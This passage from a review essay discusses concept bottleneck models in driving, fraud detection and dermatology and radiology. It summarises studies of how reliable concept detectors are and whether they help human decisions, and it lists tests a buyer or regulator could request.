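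Applying a proof about concepts to real streets requires knowing the detector's miss rate, which has to be measured on annotated images. If the detector misses 2% of pedestrians, the proof covers the other 98%, and the car's behaviour in the remaining cases depends on which other concepts are activated.

### When does a wrong grounding do no harm?

There is a good case for ignoring reasoning shortcuts when nobody reads the concepts, the rules never change, and the test data resemble the data in use. Label error is then the only error that matters. Reasoning shortcuts by definition don't increase it, and developers can measure it without annotating concepts.

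In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect fraudulent emails from six concepts, such as time pressure. Their precision and recall figures imply that it detected the request to open an attachment in only 5 of the 67 test emails that contained one, and the request for a reply in 8 of 33. Yet it classified 92.3% of the emails correctly, and giving its inference layer the annotated concepts raised accuracy only to about 93%. This shows how little a label can depend on some of its concepts, though it is not a reasoning shortcut, because the detectors learned from annotations and failed on rare concepts. The classifier would work well as an automatic filter that nobody inspects.

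But a concept layer that nobody uses is just another hidden layer, and compliance with the rules is then the only reason left to prefer the model to an ordinary network. Conditions also change more than the argument allows. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, built a melanoma classifier that explains its diagnoses. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles, was 86.5% on familiar data and 76.9% on images from a clinic left out of training. An ordinary network fell from 83.6% to 77.1%. I think the case for ignoring the concepts is right in principle for a spam filter only if someone keeps testing its labels, and the case fails for a diagnostic system as soon as the clinic changes.

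### Do people decide better with concepts?

Bogani and colleagues tested this with 705 participants in Britain, recruited online. Of these, 363 judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 sorted photographs of sparrows into two species. Each person classified ten items without being told whether their answers were right. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right on eight and wrong on two. They split participants into four groups with different amounts of help, and the table shows how often each group was right.

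| Help from the model | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that the person could change | 83% | 83% |

For the emails, all three kinds of help led to better results than no help. For the birds, only the versions with concepts led to a significant improvement. Concepts were not significantly better than the label alone in either task, and the best groups did only slightly better than the model, which was right on 80% of the items by design.

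The concepts did change how people relied on the model. When it misclassified an email, people who saw only its label were right 55% of the time, while those who also saw fixed concepts were right 68%. On the bird photographs, the help mattered most when the model was right. People then got 74% of the photographs right without help, 85% with the label, and 90% with fixed concepts.

Participants who could change concepts were more likely to change those that disagreed with the annotation. On the birds, they changed 33% of these and 5% of those that agreed. On the emails, where the concepts are more subjective, they changed 22% and 9%. But 61 of the 173 people in these two groups never changed anything. The others got 86% of the birds right, significantly more than the 79% for the label alone. This is weak evidence that changing concepts helps, since the p-value was 0.049 and people who choose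 to make changes may be more careful. Bogani and colleagues point out that the same exclusion brought no comparable improvement on the emails.

A shortcut typically produces a right label with wrong concepts, and one exploratory analysis of the bird task examined that combination. As the number of wrong concepts rose, people who could see the concepts but not change them seemed to reject correct labels more often, while people who could change them did not. The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.042), but the rise in rejections was not significant on its own. No photograph had more than two wrong concepts out of six, and the researchers had picked photographs in which all six were visible. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people would treat a model that misreads the same concept every time.

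Experts may behave differently from online participants. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) included participants with expertise in dermatology, who reported giving the model's predictions little weight. About half of their interventions corrected errors, and the rest explored how the model would respond. Bogani and colleagues point out that the study had no group without concepts, so it can't show whether the concepts helped.

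Chanda and colleagues had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 images each, first with the classifier's diagnosis and then with its explanation as well. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. They saw the same images both times, so familiarity may account for some of the gain.

The classifier in that study computes its diagnosis and the visual characteristics it displays in two separate output layers, so the diagnosis is not based on those characteristics. An explanation can therefore help a doctor without being the model's reason, if it describes the image correctly. This weakens the case for the bottleneck, since separate, well-trained concept detectors might help doctors just as much. It also strengthens the case for grounding, because a description that does not match the lesion would not help them.

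### Checks against clinicians and at other hospitals

Medical studies differ in how they establish the true concepts. Lai and colleagues had a radiologist and a sonographer annotate the ultrasound images independently, without seeing the diagnosis or the model's predictions, and a senior reader settled their disagreements. Judged against these annotations, the models predicted each of the six features in the BUS-BRA images less accurately than a model that always gives the most common answer. They still separated malignant from benign lumps better than chance, with an ROC-AUC of 0.71 to 0.73.

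*Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) also used expert labels, from a public collection of skin images called Derm7pt. Two concept models reached mean AUCs of 0.82 and 0.85 on that collection. Each figure is an average over the melanoma signs, so either model could still detect some signs poorly.

Other medical studies take concept labels from written reports instead of asking clinicians to label the images. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2026) took both the concepts and the diagnoses for about 40,000 chest X-rays from the wording of radiology reports. Its concept AUCs, between 0.72 and 0.91, therefore measure agreement with what a radiologist wrote, and a finding that the radiologist did not mention counts as absent. *ConceptM³oE* (2026) used a language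 model to extract concepts from pathology reports on children's brain tumours. The language model agreed with a pathologist in more than 85% of cases on features such as dead tissue, but only in 70–75% on dividing cells and irregular cell shapes. *ConceptM³oE* attributes the lower agreement to the subjectivity of those features, so a concept model trained on such labels would have an uncertain target.

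Few of these studies tested their concepts at a second hospital. Chanda and colleagues measured the drop in diagnostic accuracy described above. Lai and colleagues tested every model on all three image sources, including those it wasn't trained on, where worst-case training again reduced help more than it reduced harm. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026) applied a model to tumour slides from an outside collection, but a language model, not a pathologist, judged its concepts. Rafferty and colleagues leave testing at other hospitals and formal evaluation by radiologists to future work.

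Their X-ray study also includes an example of a model learning a wrong rule. A radiologist specified which findings each disease can cause. One version of the model kept these links and adjusted only their strengths, while another learned all its links from the data. The version with the radiologist's links diagnosed better (an AUC of 0.80 against 0.76). The other version learned a fairly strong link between a collapsed lung and the finding "unremarkable".

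Even identifying every concept correctly would not be enough for some diagnoses. According to *DermKG* (2026), 3,230 skin lesions had only 813 combinations of concepts, so no method that uses only the concepts could name the exact disease in more than 38.9% of cases. *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology* (2026) also estimated a ceiling, for coarser diagnoses, by letting a model with 48 concepts overfit the validation data. The model reached an average precision of 0.56, where guessing gives 0.11 and a perfect model 1.

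None of this work traces an injury or a wrong treatment to a reasoning shortcut. The driving cases are illustrations and benchmark tests, and the medical studies used stored images.

### What could a buyer or regulator ask for?

A supplier can report a separate score for every concept, next to the score of a model that always gives the most common answer. An average can hide a concept that the model detects poorly. The email classifier had a weighted average F1 of 0.81 across its concepts, but only 0.14 for attachments. Accuracy can also mislead. In the X-ray study, the concept with the highest accuracy (90%), an irregular outline at the centre of the chest, had the second-lowest AUC (0.73). *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends comparing concept predictions with expert annotations and with how much experts disagree, and checking them across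 sites and scanners. A detector could still score well by relying on something that usually accompanies the concept, as long as the test images contain it too.

For pairs of concepts whose confusion could kill someone, the buyer can ask how often the model reports each as the other. Measuring this requires images that show one concept without the other, and ordinary test sets contain few. In BDD-OIA, annotators marked pedestrians in only 0.7% of training frames, so a model that missed all of them would still be 99.3% accurate on "pedestrian" in those frames. To be 95% confident that a detector misses fewer than 1% of lone pedestrians, a tester needs about 300 images of them with no misses. This kind of test finds only the confusions someone thought to list. With 21 concepts there are 210 pairs, and the model may also confuse a concept with something it has no concept for, such as a police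 officer directing traffic.

If the rules are explicit, an engineer can replace them and check whether the model's labels are still correct. This test needs labels for the new rule but no concept annotations, and it reveals that a model confuses two concepts only if the new rule treats them differently. For example, a rule that lets an ambulance pass red lights shows whether the model separates red lights from people, but not whether it separates people from other obstacles, because the ambulance must stop for both.

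When the rules are known, a buyer can also count the possible shortcuts before anyone trains a model. Sometimes reading the rules is enough. The radiologist's table in the X-ray study links pneumonitis, consolidation and infection to pneumonia with the same strength, and to no other disease. A model that learned from diagnoses alone could swap these three findings freely, which gives it five wrong ways to name them. Rafferty and colleagues avoid this by training on concept labels. But a count shows only what could go wrong, and it depends on assumptions about the network that a model reading whole images may not meet. If the rules are also learned, a buyer has no fixed rules on which to base a count.

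A supplier can also train the model several times and compare the concepts image by image. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez did this with five detectors on the bird photographs. For one groove-billed ani, the detectors gave "grey legs" probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99, and the model misclassified the bird as a shiny cowbird. Across all the photographs, mistakes were more common when there was more disagreement about the species (a rank correlation of −0.46 between disagreement and correctness). Disagreement is a useful warning in individual cases, but it may not reveal mistakes that every training run repeats unless training pushes the models to differ, as in BEARS.

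The last thing to ask for is a trial with the people who will use the model. It should include a group that sees only the label, to show whether the concepts add anything, and cases in which the label is right but the concepts are wrong. If users can correct concepts, the supplier should report harm and gain separately, along with the error before and after correction. Simulated corrections like those in the ultrasound study don't show which concepts a doctor would choose to check, how far the doctor trusts the model or how long the checking takes. A short trial can overstate how often people check concepts in daily use. In Furby and colleagues' study, the experts intervened less and less as they got used to the model.
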